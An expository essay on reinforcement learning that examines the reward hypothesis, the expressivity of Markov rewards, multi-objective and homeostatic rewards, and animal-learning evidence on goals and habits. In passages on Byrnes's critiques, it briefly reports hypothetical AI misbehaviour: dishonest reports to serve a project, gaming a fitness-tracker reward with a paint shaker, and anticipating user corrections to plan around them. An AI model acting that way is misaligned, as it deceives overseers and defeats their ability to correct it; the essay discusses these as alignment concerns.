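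- The values are accurate enough in the states that the agent reaches or considers reaching. A robot that starts in room 3 and steps right never encounters the bad estimate that traps it in room 1. An overestimate is more dangerous than an underestimate in a place the agent would otherwise avoid, because it can draw the agent there.
- The agent can find a good action in the time available. Trying every sequence of 20 steps in the corridor would mean scoring about a million of them, although there are only two actions. Larger problems need a policy that proposes a few good candidates, and in continuous spaces even sampling has limits.

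## What a single reward signal can express and what it can teach

An agent that acts on reward, a model and a value function can do what its designer wants only if some reward function expresses it. Richard Sutton proposed in 2004 that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a single number the agent receives, the reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* examines this proposal, known as the reward hypothesis, in detail.

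In *Reward is enough*, Sutton and three DeepMind colleagues (Silver et al., 2021) added the hypothesis that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. A designer could get almost any single ability by rewarding it directly, for example by giving an agent a reward for each object it identifies correctly. The paper makes the stronger claim that perception, language, planning and other abilities would arise as by-products of pursuing one simple reward.

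Either of the two hypotheses could be true without the other. An agent might learn to see, talk and plan by pursuing a crude reward, even if no reward function expresses exactly what its designer wants. An agent might also learn nothing from a reward function that expresses the designer's aim perfectly, for example if a robot is rewarded only for reaching the exit of a maze and never finds it.

### The argument that reward is enough

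Silver and colleagues start from the premise that intelligence is a flexible ability to achieve goals, and that cumulative reward can represent a wide variety of goals. They include goals that involve trade-offs between objectives or attitudes to risk, as well as vague goals that a person can only judge by seeing the result.

The next premise is that an agent in a rich environment needs many abilities, even when its reward is simple. To avoid hunger, a squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, decide where to store them, remember the places and mislead thieves. A kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would benefit from understanding conversation, because what people say can help it predict the next mess. If high reward requires these abilities, any agent that achieves it must have them.

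Silver and colleagues also argue that the choice of reward matters little. Their example is an agent that receives +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might need to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help, and eventually start a company.

The last premise is that a powerful agent can learn all this by trial and error. The main evidence is AlphaZero, which learned openings, tactics and endgames in Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had treated these as separate problems. But Go is a far simpler environment than a kitchen, and a pebble collector could easily settle for picking up the pebbles on one beach. Silver and colleagues don't guarantee how much experience an agent would need, and they accept that learning fails in some artificial environments. They call this premise a conjecture, and most of the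 argument's practical importance depends on it.

The hypothesis leaves open what goes on inside the agent. Silver and colleagues expect an animal to need many subgoals, such as foraging and fleeing, to maximise its overall reward. An agent could represent those subgoals explicitly, and reward would still have been enough to produce it. *Reward is Enough*, a set of McGill University course slides on the paper, suggests "Interaction + Goals are enough" as perhaps a better slogan. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, objects that the hypothesis overlaps with radical behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by its history of reinforcement. Silver and colleagues see a difference because a reinforcement learner can build and use internal states.

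### An aim that no reward function expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested whether reward can represent goals. They described a goal in three ways: as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of the paths an agent might take. They then asked whether some reward function that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state gives values that match the goal. For each kind of goal, they proved that in some cases no such reward function exists.

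For example, suppose a robot alternates between two hospital wards, A and B, on a fixed timetable that starts in A. On each visit it labels the medicine trays red or blue, which doesn't affect where it goes next. The designer wants the wards to have different colours so that nobody confuses their trays, but doesn't mind which ward gets which colour. The state is the ward, so there are four policies, RR, RB, BR and BB, where the first letter is the colour used in A and the second is the colour used in B. The designer accepts RB and BR and rejects RR and BB.

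The discounted number of visits to each ward is the same under every policy. With γ = 0.9, it is n_A = 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 5.26 for ward A and n_B = 4.74 for ward B. The value of RB at the start is therefore

V(RB) = n_A·r(A, red) + n_B·r(B, blue)

and the other three values have the same form. Adding the values of the two acceptable policies uses each of the four possible rewards once. So does adding the values of the two unacceptable ones. Hence

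V(RB) + V(BR) = V(RR) + V(BB)

But the aim requires V(RB) and V(BR) each to exceed both V(RR) and V(BB), which would make the left side larger than the right. No choice of rewards can satisfy both requirements.

The designer might pick one of the acceptable policies and give a reward of 1 for red in A and 1 for blue in B. RB then earns 10, and the robot behaves well. But BR, which the designer likes equally, earns 0, less than either unacceptable policy. If ward A runs out of red labels, the robot has to use blue there, and it keeps using blue in B because that is still rewarded, so both wards end up with the same colour.

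The problem is solved if the state includes the last colour the robot used and the reward is 1 whenever the new colour is different. The robot can start with either colour, and both acceptable policies earn 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, while repeating a colour loses a reward. If ward A has only blue labels, the robot now uses red in B. Remembering the last move similarly fixes another of Abel and colleagues' examples, in which an agent may choose any direction across a grid but should always move in the same one.

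Remembering one colour takes little memory, but some aims depend on much more of the past. If an agent sees one of two colours on each of ten visits, there are 1,024 possible histories. Abel and colleagues doubt that an agent could learn from rewards that depend on arbitrary histories.

Abel and colleagues also tested how often a set of acceptable policies has no matching reward function. They drew random sets in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every condition, some sets had no matching reward function, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets of policies are not much like people's aims, so these results don't show how often designers will run into this problem. A designer who knows the environment and can list the acceptable policies can use Abel and colleagues' efficient algorithm, which either finds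 a suitable reward function or shows that none exists.

The theorem doesn't apply to every environment, although Abel and Ho restate it informally as if it did. In an environment with only one state, a reward of 1 for every acceptable action and 0 for the rest always works.

### Five conditions on an aim

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* gives general conditions under which reward can express an aim. It treats an aim as a set of preferences between probability distributions over histories of observations and actions. A reward function that depends only on the latest step can express these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility, and the fifth is new. The result allows the discount factor to vary from step to step. A version of the proof exists in Lean, a language for computer-checked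 mathematics.

| Axiom | What it requires | An aim that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good | Serving both justice and mercy, if there is no way to compare them |
| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z | Following a committee whose majority votes go round in a circle |
| Independence | Mixing X and Y with the same third prospect, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better | Delivering as many trays as possible with at most a 10% chance of a collision |
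| Continuity | If X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y | Never accepting any added risk to a patient for the sake of more deliveries |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two futures multiplies the difference in their worth by a factor that depends only on that step | Using different label colours in two wards |

The collision limit violates independence. Suppose a fast route delivers two trays with a 20% chance of a collision, and a slow route delivers one tray with no risk. The slow route is better because the fast one breaks the limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot goes out at all. The fast route is now better, because it delivers one tray on average, compared with half a tray for the slow route, and its 10% chance of a collision is within the limit. No reward function can reproduce this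 reversal, because the coin toss halves the difference in expected reward between the routes without changing its sign.

This may be a defect of the aim rather than of reward. It seems odd that a coin toss should make a dangerous route acceptable, and a designer who agrees could replace the limit with a penalty for each collision. If the penalty is worth more than five trays, the slow route is better with or without the coin. But some limits, such as a legal cap on the accident rate, are a fixed part of the task, and then the designer needs a method that handles constraints directly.

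A penalty can also approximate the rule about patients, and the approximation may be close enough in practice, but it isn't the same rule. If the penalty for an injury equals the reward for a million trays, the robot will accept an extra risk of injury for one more tray as long as that risk is below one in a million.

Completeness requires that, given any two outcomes, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) ask how anyone could measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast on the same scale. They suggest that researchers keep using reward, but be aware of what the axioms behind it exclude and be open to other ways of describing an agent's goals.

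The fifth axiom is easier to understand as an equation. Write u for the numerical worth of a history, and t·F for a future F with the step t in front of it. For any two futures F and G, the axiom requires

u(t·F) − u(t·G) = γ(t)·(u(F) − u(G))

where γ(t) is between 0 and 1. A common first step can therefore shrink the difference between two futures but never reverse it. In the label example, F could be "blue in B" and G "red in B". F is better after red in A, and G is better after blue in A, so the axiom fails.

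A reward that can depend on the whole history can express any preferences that satisfy the first four axioms, even if they violate the fifth. The designer can set the reward at each step to the change in the value of the history so far. No reward can express preferences that violate any of the first four axioms, however much of the past it takes into account, because preferences based on expected total reward always satisfy all four.

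### Several objectives and a running total

In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues reply to Silver and colleagues that most real tasks involve several conflicting objectives. They accept that a single reward number can account for some abilities, including learning and imitation, but argue that intelligent agents in general need a vector of rewards, with a separate number for each objective.

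They argue in part that adding up weighted objectives rules out some good compromises. Suppose one plan delivers ten meals to ward A and none to ward B, another does the reverse, and a third delivers four to each. If a meal earns w in ward A and 1 − w in ward B, the balanced plan earns 4, but one of the other plans always earns at least 5. A designer who cares most about the worse-served ward wants the balanced plan, but no choice of weights gives it the highest score.

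A single reward can still select the balanced plan if the robot keeps track of both totals. The designer could set the reward at the end of the day to the smaller total, which gives 4 for the balanced plan and 0 for the others. So this example shows a limit of weighted sums, not of single rewards in general. Vamplew and colleagues have a stronger case with strict priorities, such as the rule about patients, because these violate continuity. They also point out that an agent that receives each reward separately can learn about all of them at once and adapt quickly when priorities change.

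Attitudes to risk can also require an agent to keep a running total of its rewards. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* describes an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to receive another 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives the highest average total, 1.5. But if the agent dislikes variation enough, it should choose the opposite of what it got the first time, so that the total is always 1, and this requires remembering the first reward. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) works out when rewards without such memory can express aims that are risk-sensitive, have several objectives, or are "modal", meaning that they concern what an agent could do as well as what it does.

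In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) develop a general method that uses the running total. Their agents add to the state a number called the stock, which tracks the reward so far, and learn the whole probability distribution of the return instead of only its average. With both, an agent can maximise the expected utility of its return, or balance a high return against violating a constraint. Abel and Ho give the example of keeping a total within a range. A robot that should deliver between 8 and 12 meals has good reason to deliver another when its stock is 7, but not when it is 12. Ávila Pires and colleagues show how to turn some of these problems into ordinary reward problems with the stock in the state. They also prove that planning with averages alone cannot solve all the problems their method can.

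A stock can come close to being an explicit goal, because it can set how much an agent has left to do as well as record what it has done. Suppose a robot has learned to finish with a stock of exactly 10 from any starting stock. An engineer who wants only seven meals can set the starting stock to 3, and the robot will change its behaviour without further learning.

### Why an inexpressible aim does not call for an internal goal

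An agent does not always need an internal goal when reward cannot express its designer's aim. In the label example, a table with two entries, red in A and blue in B, satisfies the designer completely, yet it contains no description of the aim. The designer could program the table directly, or the robot could copy it from a nurse. The theorem rules out only one way of communicating the aim to a learner, so we cannot infer from it what the learner must contain.

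An explicit goal would not solve the problem by itself either. The simplest kind of goal is a state to reach, which reward can easily express by giving the robot 1 on arrival. "The two wards have different colours" is not a state of the robot's world unless the state includes the colours it has used. A robot with a goal variable would therefore need the same extra memory as a robot with a reward function.

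Abel and Ho compare several languages for describing goals. They rate goals written in first-order logic as no more expressive than ordinary rewards. Goals in temporal logic, which can describe the order of events, are more expressive. But an agent following such a goal has to keep a record of which events have already happened, and the designer could give the same record to an agent that works from reward.

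### What one reward signal can teach

Even when a reward function expresses an aim perfectly, the agent has to learn from it. In *Reward Is Not Enough*, Byrnes (2021) argues that a single reward signal is often a poor teacher. His first example is a young songbird. The bird has to learn to sing, so better singing should bring more reward. But it also has to decide whether to practise or look for food, and for that decision practice should be more rewarding when it sings worse, because that is when it most needs to practise. Rewarding improvement instead doesn't help, because a bad singer that improves slowly would get little reward for practising.

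Byrnes considers giving the bird an explicit goal, such as the thought "I want to be able to sing well", much as an adult human might want to get out of debt. But most birds probably cannot form such a thought, and evolution would need some way to find it in the brain and mark it as desirable. Byrnes describes a solution from research on birds' brains, in which different areas receive different rewards. The area that controls the song gets more reward for better singing, and the area that decides what to do gets more reward for practising when the singing is bad.

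In principle, one distant reward could teach both. If the bird were rewarded only for finding a mate, practice would have a high value for a bad singer because it leads to better songs later. But the bird would have to discover which of its thousands of earlier sounds and decisions had helped. Byrnes's example is convincing as a claim about what an animal can learn in one lifetime.

Another of Byrnes's examples concerns perception. Ned is camping when he hears a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him. If his brain then adjusted every connection to make such a bad experience less likely, he might become less keen on camping, which is fine. But he might also learn to keep his eyes shut when he hears scuttling, or to stop recognising spiders. Byrnes calls this wishful thinking and concludes that parts of the brain must learn to be accurate, whether the news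 is good or bad.

The danger depends on where the penalty comes from. If it comes from the bite, failing to see spiders will get Ned bitten more often, and further learning can correct the mistake. But if the penalty comes from his own recognition of the spider, failing to see it removes the penalty. An agent whose reward depends on its own perception should therefore not train that perception to increase reward. DreamerV3 and MuZero already train their models to make accurate predictions rather than to predict high rewards.

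Byrnes applies the same idea to a future AI that designs solar panels and reports on its work. If one reward trains both its designs and its words, it might learn to say whatever helps the project. Byrnes would give the part that chooses words a separate reward for clear and honest communication.

The remaining objection is that Silver and colleagues don't clearly separate learning within a lifetime from evolution. If evolution counts as the learner and reproductive success as the reward, then reward was enough to produce intelligence, since humans exist. If the claim is that an animal learns everything during its life from a single reward, Byrnes thinks it is mostly false, because brains also rely on inborn circuits, prediction and several kinds of reward. Vamplew and colleagues draw the same distinction. They also argue that one signal could not handle both pain and hunger, because pain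 needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days. Silver and colleagues do suggest that evolution may explain the brain of a newborn, and that learning from an internal reward may explain how that brain develops into an adult one.

Byrnes anticipates the reply that an agent with several parts and several training signals is just a more sophisticated reinforcement learner. *Reward is enough* supports that reading, since it allows an agent to learn from predictions of what it will observe, from its own value estimates and by watching others, as long as these help it gain more reward. On this reading, the two sides mostly agree about how to build an agent, but the title then overstates what the paper defends, because reward defines success while the agent learns much of its behavior from other signals.

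None of these other signals has to be an explicit goal, meaning a description of an outcome to bring about. The bird's extra signal is a second reward, and Ned's perception could learn from its prediction errors.

### The Era of Experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) return to the subject and argue that AI systems have relied too much on human judgement and should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. They want "grounded" rewards, which come from the environment, such as exam results or the strength of a new material. A person's report that a cake tasted good also counts as grounded, but an expert's opinion of the recipe doesn't. Their examples include AlphaProof, which started from about a hundred thousand human-written formal proofs and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof-checking system.

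They still write that a single reward "may be sufficient" to produce broadly capable intelligence, but they now add that it doesn't seem to fit a general-purpose assistant that has to do whatever its user wants. They propose a neural network that calculates a suitable reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the world. The reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken for a user who wants to get fitter, or on exam results for one who wants to learn Spanish. Feedback from the user would adjust the network over time.

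Silver and Sutton suggest that this can still count as one reward, with the user's satisfaction as the overall objective and the changing rewards as means of achieving it. That preserves the hypothesis but brings a description of the desired outcome back into the system. The request "Help me learn Spanish" is an explicit goal of the agent if the policy takes it as input and can act on a new request immediately, but not if the request only selects the reward for further training.

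In his reply, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes agrees that powerful future AIs may well be reinforcement learners, but he doesn't think the proposed rewards would make them safe. An agent rewarded for the steps a fitness tracker records could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. Silver and Sutton expect user feedback to correct many such mistakes by trial and error, though they admit that it cannot guarantee perfect alignment. Byrnes expects such feedback to fail once an agent can anticipate the corrections and plan around them.

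Sutton has continued to argue for learning from experience, including in a talk that Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025) describes as his first large public lecture since receiving the Turing Award.

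## When what is rewarded changes

A reward function that expresses an aim exactly can still go out of date. In the hospital corridor, the ward that needs the medicines might move from room 6 to room 1. The room values an agent has already learned would then still lead it toward room 6, and how quickly it recovers depends on how it chooses its actions.

### Old values under a new reward

Suppose that entering room 1 now gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and that room 6 has become an ordinary room with no reward. The agent is in room 3. It has the new reward function and a correct model of the corridor, but it still uses the values it learned while always stepping right. If it looks one step ahead, stepping right scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and stepping left scores 0.9 × 0.729 = 0.66, so it goes right. The new reward doesn't affect the choice because neither step reaches room 1.

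If the agent looks two steps ahead, stepping left twice earns the new reward on the second step, for a score of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Stepping right twice earns nothing and ends in room 5, for a score of 0.9² × 1 = 0.81, so the agent now goes left.

The 0.81 comes entirely from the stored value of room 5. Stored values reflect the aim the agent had when it learned them, so when the aim changes, the agent has to plan far enough ahead to override them. This takes three steps from room 4 and four from room 5. An agent that looks only one step ahead gets stuck between the two rooms, as it did when the engineer edited its predicted rewards.

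Even a lookahead that reaches the new reward may be too short. If the old reward had been 10, every stored value would be ten times as large, and stepping right twice would score 8.1, compared with 0.9 for going to the new reward. The agent would have to look 23 steps ahead before discounting shrank the old values enough for the new reward to score higher.

An agent without a model can't use the news at all. It keeps acting on its old values until experience has corrected them.

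### Latent learning

Animals face the same problem whenever food appears somewhere new. In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik put rats in a maze once a day. One group found food in the goal box every day, and a second group found none until day 11. On day 12 the second group did as well as the first, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*. Tolman and Honzik concluded that these rats had learned the layout of the maze without reward, but didn't use the knowledge until they had a reason to.

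A learner that stores only values would have learned nothing in the first ten days, since every return was 0. If it updates each place's value from the value of the next, the first rewarded run changes only the value of the last place before the food, and it takes many more runs to change the values near the entrance. If it averages whole returns, that first run credits every place on the path, including the wrong turnings the rat took. A model of the maze explains the sudden improvement more naturally. We can't conclude that the rats had a goal variable, though, because a planner with a model and a newly learned reward would improve just as fast.

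### Making the reward worthless

In a second kind of experiment, the food stays in the same place but its value to the animal changes. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the first report of the outcome devaluation effect, by Adams and Dickinson in 1981. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The experimenters then let some of the rats eat pellets and made them ill with an injection of lithium chloride, while other rats had the pellets and the illness at separate times. After several pairings, the first group ate fewer pellets. When the experimenters returned the lever, that group also pressed it less.

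During this final test the lever delivered nothing. If it had delivered pellets, the rat could have learned from pressing that it now had a bad result. Without pellets, the rat had to combine two things it had learned separately: that pressing produces pellets, and that pellets are now unpleasant. A stored value for pressing would still be high, because nothing bad had ever followed a press.

Abel and Ho note that researchers take this kind of flexibility as evidence for a goal representation. That is reasonable under the psychologists' definition, which *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* quotes from Sutton and Barto's textbook. Under that definition, behaviour is goal-directed if it depends on knowing what results are worth and which actions produce them. But PlaNet, which predicts rewards and searches for actions that earn them, could also pass a devaluation test if someone updated its reward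 predictor. Devaluation tests can distinguish planning from the use of stored values, but they can't distinguish a planner that has a description of an outcome from one that has a learned reward function.

Rats may have to experience a food's loss of value before it affects how much they press a lever for that food. In several experiments that Balleine and Dickinson ran in the early 1990s, thirsty rats pressed a lever for sucrose in one session and became ill immediately afterwards. They pressed less in a later test only if they had tasted the sucrose again before the test. Robert Rescorla, however, found a reduction without a second tasting.

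Balleine and colleagues suspected that the distance between the action and the reward made the difference. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order. Half pulled a chain and then pressed a lever, and the others did the reverse. Eight rats received an injection that made them ill straight after their session with sucrose, and the other eight received it six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the sucrose. The next day, the first eight performed the action closer to the sucrose less often than the others did, but the groups did not differ in the earlier action. In a second experiment, tasting the sucrose again reduced the earlier action and had no effect on the later one.

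The first result looks like a one-step lookahead, which would detect a changed reward only when it is one action away. The second result doesn't fit this, because a new taste of sucrose doesn't extend the lookahead. Balleine and colleagues propose two processes, one in which cues close to the reward directly affect the nearby action, and another in which the earlier action depends on the value the rat has experienced.

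### How habits form

Long training can remove the effect of devaluation. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* (2024) describes the classic finding that animals and people stop responding for a devalued outcome after moderate training but keep responding after extensive training. Psychologists call this persistent behaviour a habit.

Daw, Niv and Dayan explained this in 2005 as a competition between planning with a model and looking up stored values. In their account, the brain estimates how uncertain each method is and follows the more certain one. Planning is more certain at first because each experience improves the model, whereas a distant reward needs many repetitions to affect the stored value of an early action. With more training the stored values become accurate, while planning still makes some error at every simulated step. The brain therefore switches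 to the stored values, which don't reflect the illness. The account also explains that actions near the reward stay flexible for longer because planning them takes fewer steps.

*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (2011) keeps the two methods but bases the choice between them on time. Planning is slow, so an animal should plan only when a better decision is likely to be worth the delay. In the model's test case, a rat must press a lever and then enter the food tray to get a reward of 1. Poisoning changes that reward to −1.

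Both accounts treat long training as the usual route to habit. Dickinson (1985) had already argued that habits form when an animal loses track of the connection between its action and the reward, not because of the amount of training itself. A well-trained rat presses at a steady rate, so it no longer experiences what happens to its food when it presses more or less. In support, he reported that even brief training produces habits when the rate of pressing has little effect on the rate of reward.

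Later experiments make a simple count of sessions look even less useful:

- In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* (2017), a lever slid into the cage at the start of each trial. The 13 rats were sensitive to devaluation after one session, but had lost that sensitivity by the sixth.
- *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* (2022) found that rats pressing for alcohol were still sensitive after 50 sessions, and again after at least 100, although individual rats changed in both directions.
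- Rats in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (2017) were insensitive after two sessions and after eight, sensitive after 16, and insensitive again after extended training.

Dickinson's explanation fits the alcohol result well, because those rats earned a reward for about every third press, so pressing more always brought more rewards. It doesn't explain why some rats were insensitive at the start. Neither does the account of Daw, Niv and Dayan, in which planning should dominate early training. The broad distinction between planned and stored choices has held up better than any one rule for when an animal switches between them.

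### Recalculating the values

An artificial agent with a model can update its values without taking a step. It replaces each room's value with the best one-step score under the new reward function, and repeats this until the values stop changing. In the corridor, five passes are enough to correct the values for rooms 2 to 6, which become 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and 0.656. After that, the agent goes left from every room even if it looks only one step ahead.

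The agent can make this repair without a goal if it has the new reward function and time to calculate, but both can be hard to get. Somebody has to give the agent the new reward function, or the agent has to learn from experience that the old one is wrong. In a large task, the agent can't visit every state even in simulation, and changing the values means retraining a neural network. DreamerV3, which follows its policy without planning, would also have to retrain the policy. Some agents reduce the work by storing successor features, which record what the agent will encounter under a given policy separately from what those things are worth.

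Recalculation makes sense for a ward that moves once a year, but it is a poor way to handle hunger, which rises and falls repeatedly throughout the day.

### Making hunger part of the state

The reward for eating seems to change between breakfast and lunch, but it can be part of one fixed reward function if the state includes how hungry the animal is. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, work this out in detail. They describe the body by a list of quantities, such as glucose and temperature, each with a setpoint, meaning its ideal level. The drive D measures how far the body is from its setpoints:

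D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here h₁ is the current level of the first quantity, h₁* is its setpoint, and n and m set how sharply the drive grows with distance. The reward for an outcome that changes the body by K is the reduction in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose n = 4, m = 2, and a meal provides two units of food. For a rat that is five units short of food and needs nothing else, the meal lowers the drive from 25 to 9, a reward of 16. If the rat is only two units short, the reward is 4. If it is already full, the meal pushes it past the setpoint and the reward is −4. If the rat is five units short of both food and water, the reward is only 8.8, because most of the remaining drive comes from thirst. Keramati and Gutkin point to experiments in which one need reduces an animal's interest in satisfying another.

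They also prove that an animal with this reward function keeps its body as close to the setpoints as possible, provided that it discounts the future. For a path that starts with drive D₀ and ends at the setpoints, the discounted rewards add up to

D₀ − (1 − γ)·(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The sum in brackets is the total discounted deviation along the way, so maximizing the reward minimizes this deviation. Without discounting, the second term vanishes and the path no longer matters. For example, a rat with a drive of 25 could reduce it straight to 0 or let it rise to 100 first. Both paths give a total reward of 25 when γ = 1. With γ = 0.9, the direct path still gives 25, but the detour gives −75 + 0.9 × 100 = 15.

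Animals can learn to act before a quantity such as body temperature leaves its setpoint, whereas a thermostat reacts only after the temperature has moved. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, animals received a warning signal each day before an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the signal came without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, an agent learns to warm itself at the signal because this reduces the later deviation from the setpoint.

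Whether the setpoint is an explicit goal depends on how the agent uses it, as with a stored copy of the reward function. An agent that acts on stored values has to relearn them when the setpoint moves. Keramati and Gutkin also describe a model-based version that predicts each action's outcome and calculates how much it would reduce the current drive. A new setpoint changes that agent's behaviour at once, so the setpoint passes the swapping test.

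The same difference matters for new needs. An agent that stores a value for every combination of place and hunger has to experience those combinations before it can act well in them. With ten levels of hunger and ten of thirst, a building with 1,000 rooms has 100,000 states. A model removes the need for much of this experience, as rats seem to show. Balleine and colleagues describe experiments in which hungry rats learned a chain of actions to get food and then ate until they were full. The rats performed the earlier action in the chain less often only after they had eaten the training pellets while full. An agent with a table of stored values would also have had to practise the action while full, but the rats did not.

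Animals sometimes need even less experience. The forum post *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* describes an experiment in which rats learned that a cue predicted an unpleasantly salty liquid. When the rats were later short of salt for the first time, they approached the cue immediately, even though the liquid had never tasted pleasant to them.

*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) later applied the homeostatic theory to the brain's response to sodium, and *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024) applied it to feeding over long periods. But Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that the theory covers only rewards that correspond to something the body regulates, and they leave open how to extend it to company or novelty.

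### Choosing a goal and pursuing it

In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield (2019) extend setpoints to people's long-term aims, such as financial stability or professional status. They start from what they call the reward paradox. A video game gives an agent points, but nothing in nature scores an animal's actions. The animal has only sensations, such as the taste of an apple, and must work out their value itself.

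They accept that hunger could count as part of the state, but find this harder to defend for moods and moral attitudes. A hamburger is worth less to someone who is nervous before an exam, and less still to a committed vegetarian. A designer can mathematically include nervousness and vegetarianism in the state as well, but in practice each addition multiplies the number of states.

Juechems and Summerfield propose instead that an agent choose a goal and then reduce the distance to it. A school student who had to compare every possible future would never finish. If she first decides to become a lawyer, she can work out that she needs to get into law school, so she needs good exam results and should perhaps stay in tonight. This is a plausible description of how people plan, but she still needs some way to judge that law is a better goal than medicine in the first place. Juechems and Summerfield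 also say that a full theory would have to explain how people learn which states help to achieve which goals.

Some of Juechems and Summerfield's evidence fits a setpoint better than it fits maximising reward. They cite taxi drivers who go home once they have earned a fixed amount, even when customers are plentiful. Their own experiment is less decisive. Participants filled a virtual zoo with lions and elephants and were paid according to whichever animal they had fewer of. Their choices depended about equally on what was on offer and on which animal they were short of. But an ordinary reward maximiser that kept count of both animals would also try to balance them, because the payment rewarded balance. Juechems and Summerfield point out that the animals ultimately converted into money, and that people also do things just because they are pleasant, such as eating dessert when full.

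### Rewriting the goal as part of the state

Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, shows how closely these repairs are related. He describes a two-level agent. At the upper level, it chooses a goal g, which may depend on its own condition. At the lower level, it learns to reach g, earning a reward of 1 when it does. He points out that any such agent can be rewritten as a single decision process with a larger state.

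In the corridor, the larger state is a pair such as (room 3, g = 6) or (room 3, g = 1). The reward function never changes, because it always gives 1 when the room number equals g. Choosing a new goal is an action that changes g but not the room. The agent therefore needs only one policy and no separate procedure for choosing goals. The goal remains as one coordinate of the state, like hunger in the homeostatic theory.

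In principle, therefore, an agent does not need explicit goals to handle this kind of changing aim. With unlimited experience, it could learn the right action for every pair from reward alone. Gershman sees the advantage of goals as computational, because once the agent has fixed one, it has a much smaller problem left to solve.

Suppose there are 1,000 places, two possible moves from each, and 100 possible goals. The combined process has 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 states. If the agent can either move or pick any goal on each step, it has 102 actions in each state, and therefore 10.2 million action values to learn. With the goal fixed, there are 1,000 states and 2,000 action values.

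An agent saves work if it pursues only a few of the 100 goals, or if it can calculate the state values for a goal when it adopts that goal and discard them afterwards. If it instead learned a separate set of state values for every goal, it would still end up with 100,000 values.

A fixed goal may also reduce the number of places the agent has to distinguish. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, give the example of a walk to the park. You can treat all the routes as equivalent if you only want to get there, but if you also want coffee, you have to separate the routes that pass your favourite café from those that don't. Someone who has stopped noticing cafés will therefore have trouble when they next want coffee. An agent that expects its goals to change should keep more detail in its model than its present goal requires.

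Committing to a goal also has a drawback. Suppose the robot is in room 3 on its way to room 6 when an urgent request comes from room 1. If it reconsiders only on arrival, it takes eight steps to reach room 1, three to room 6 and five back, instead of two. An agent that solved the combined process exactly would take the change into account at every step. Gershman notes that people also tend to persist with unpromising goals, but suggests persistence can be useful when many goals compete for attention, computation is limited or rewards are sparse.

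## What high-dimensional continuous worlds cost

A thousand places and a hundred possible goals make only 100,000 combined states, but a robot arm needs a far larger table. The state of an arm with seven joints is described by 14 numbers, an angle and a speed for each joint. If a designer divides the range of each number into 10 cells, a table of values has 10¹⁴ entries and takes up 800 terabytes at eight bytes per entry. The cells are still coarse, since each angle cell covers 30 degrees for a joint that turns through 300 degrees. Halving the width of every cell would multiply the number of entries by 2¹⁴, or 16,384.

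With 10 levels of torque (turning force) per joint, the arm also has 10⁷ possible actions at every step. Updating every value once by considering each combination of state, action and next state takes 10³⁵ operations, or about 3 × 10¹⁸ years at a billion operations a second. If each action led to exactly one next state, the update would still take about 32,000 years.

Richard Bellman called this exponential growth the curse of dimensionality. It affects even problems that sound small. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* calculates the computing time for a model of when to replace a bus engine, with mileage divided into 175 levels. Updating all the values once takes 61 microseconds for one bus, about three days for a fleet of three, and 27 million years for a fleet of five.

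### The worst case for computing values

A grid might be an inefficient method. Chow and Tsitsiklis (1989), in *The Complexity of Dynamic Programming*, asked how much work any algorithm must do. In their setting, a state has n coordinates and an action has m, all between 0 and 1. Rewards and transition probabilities are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that they change from point to point at no more than a fixed rate. In each query, the algorithm names a state, an action and a possible next state, and receives the reward and the probability density of that transition. It must use these queries to give every state a value within ε of the optimal one.

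Chow and Tsitsiklis proved that in the worst case the number of queries grows at least in proportion to

(1/((1 − γ)ε))^(2n+m)

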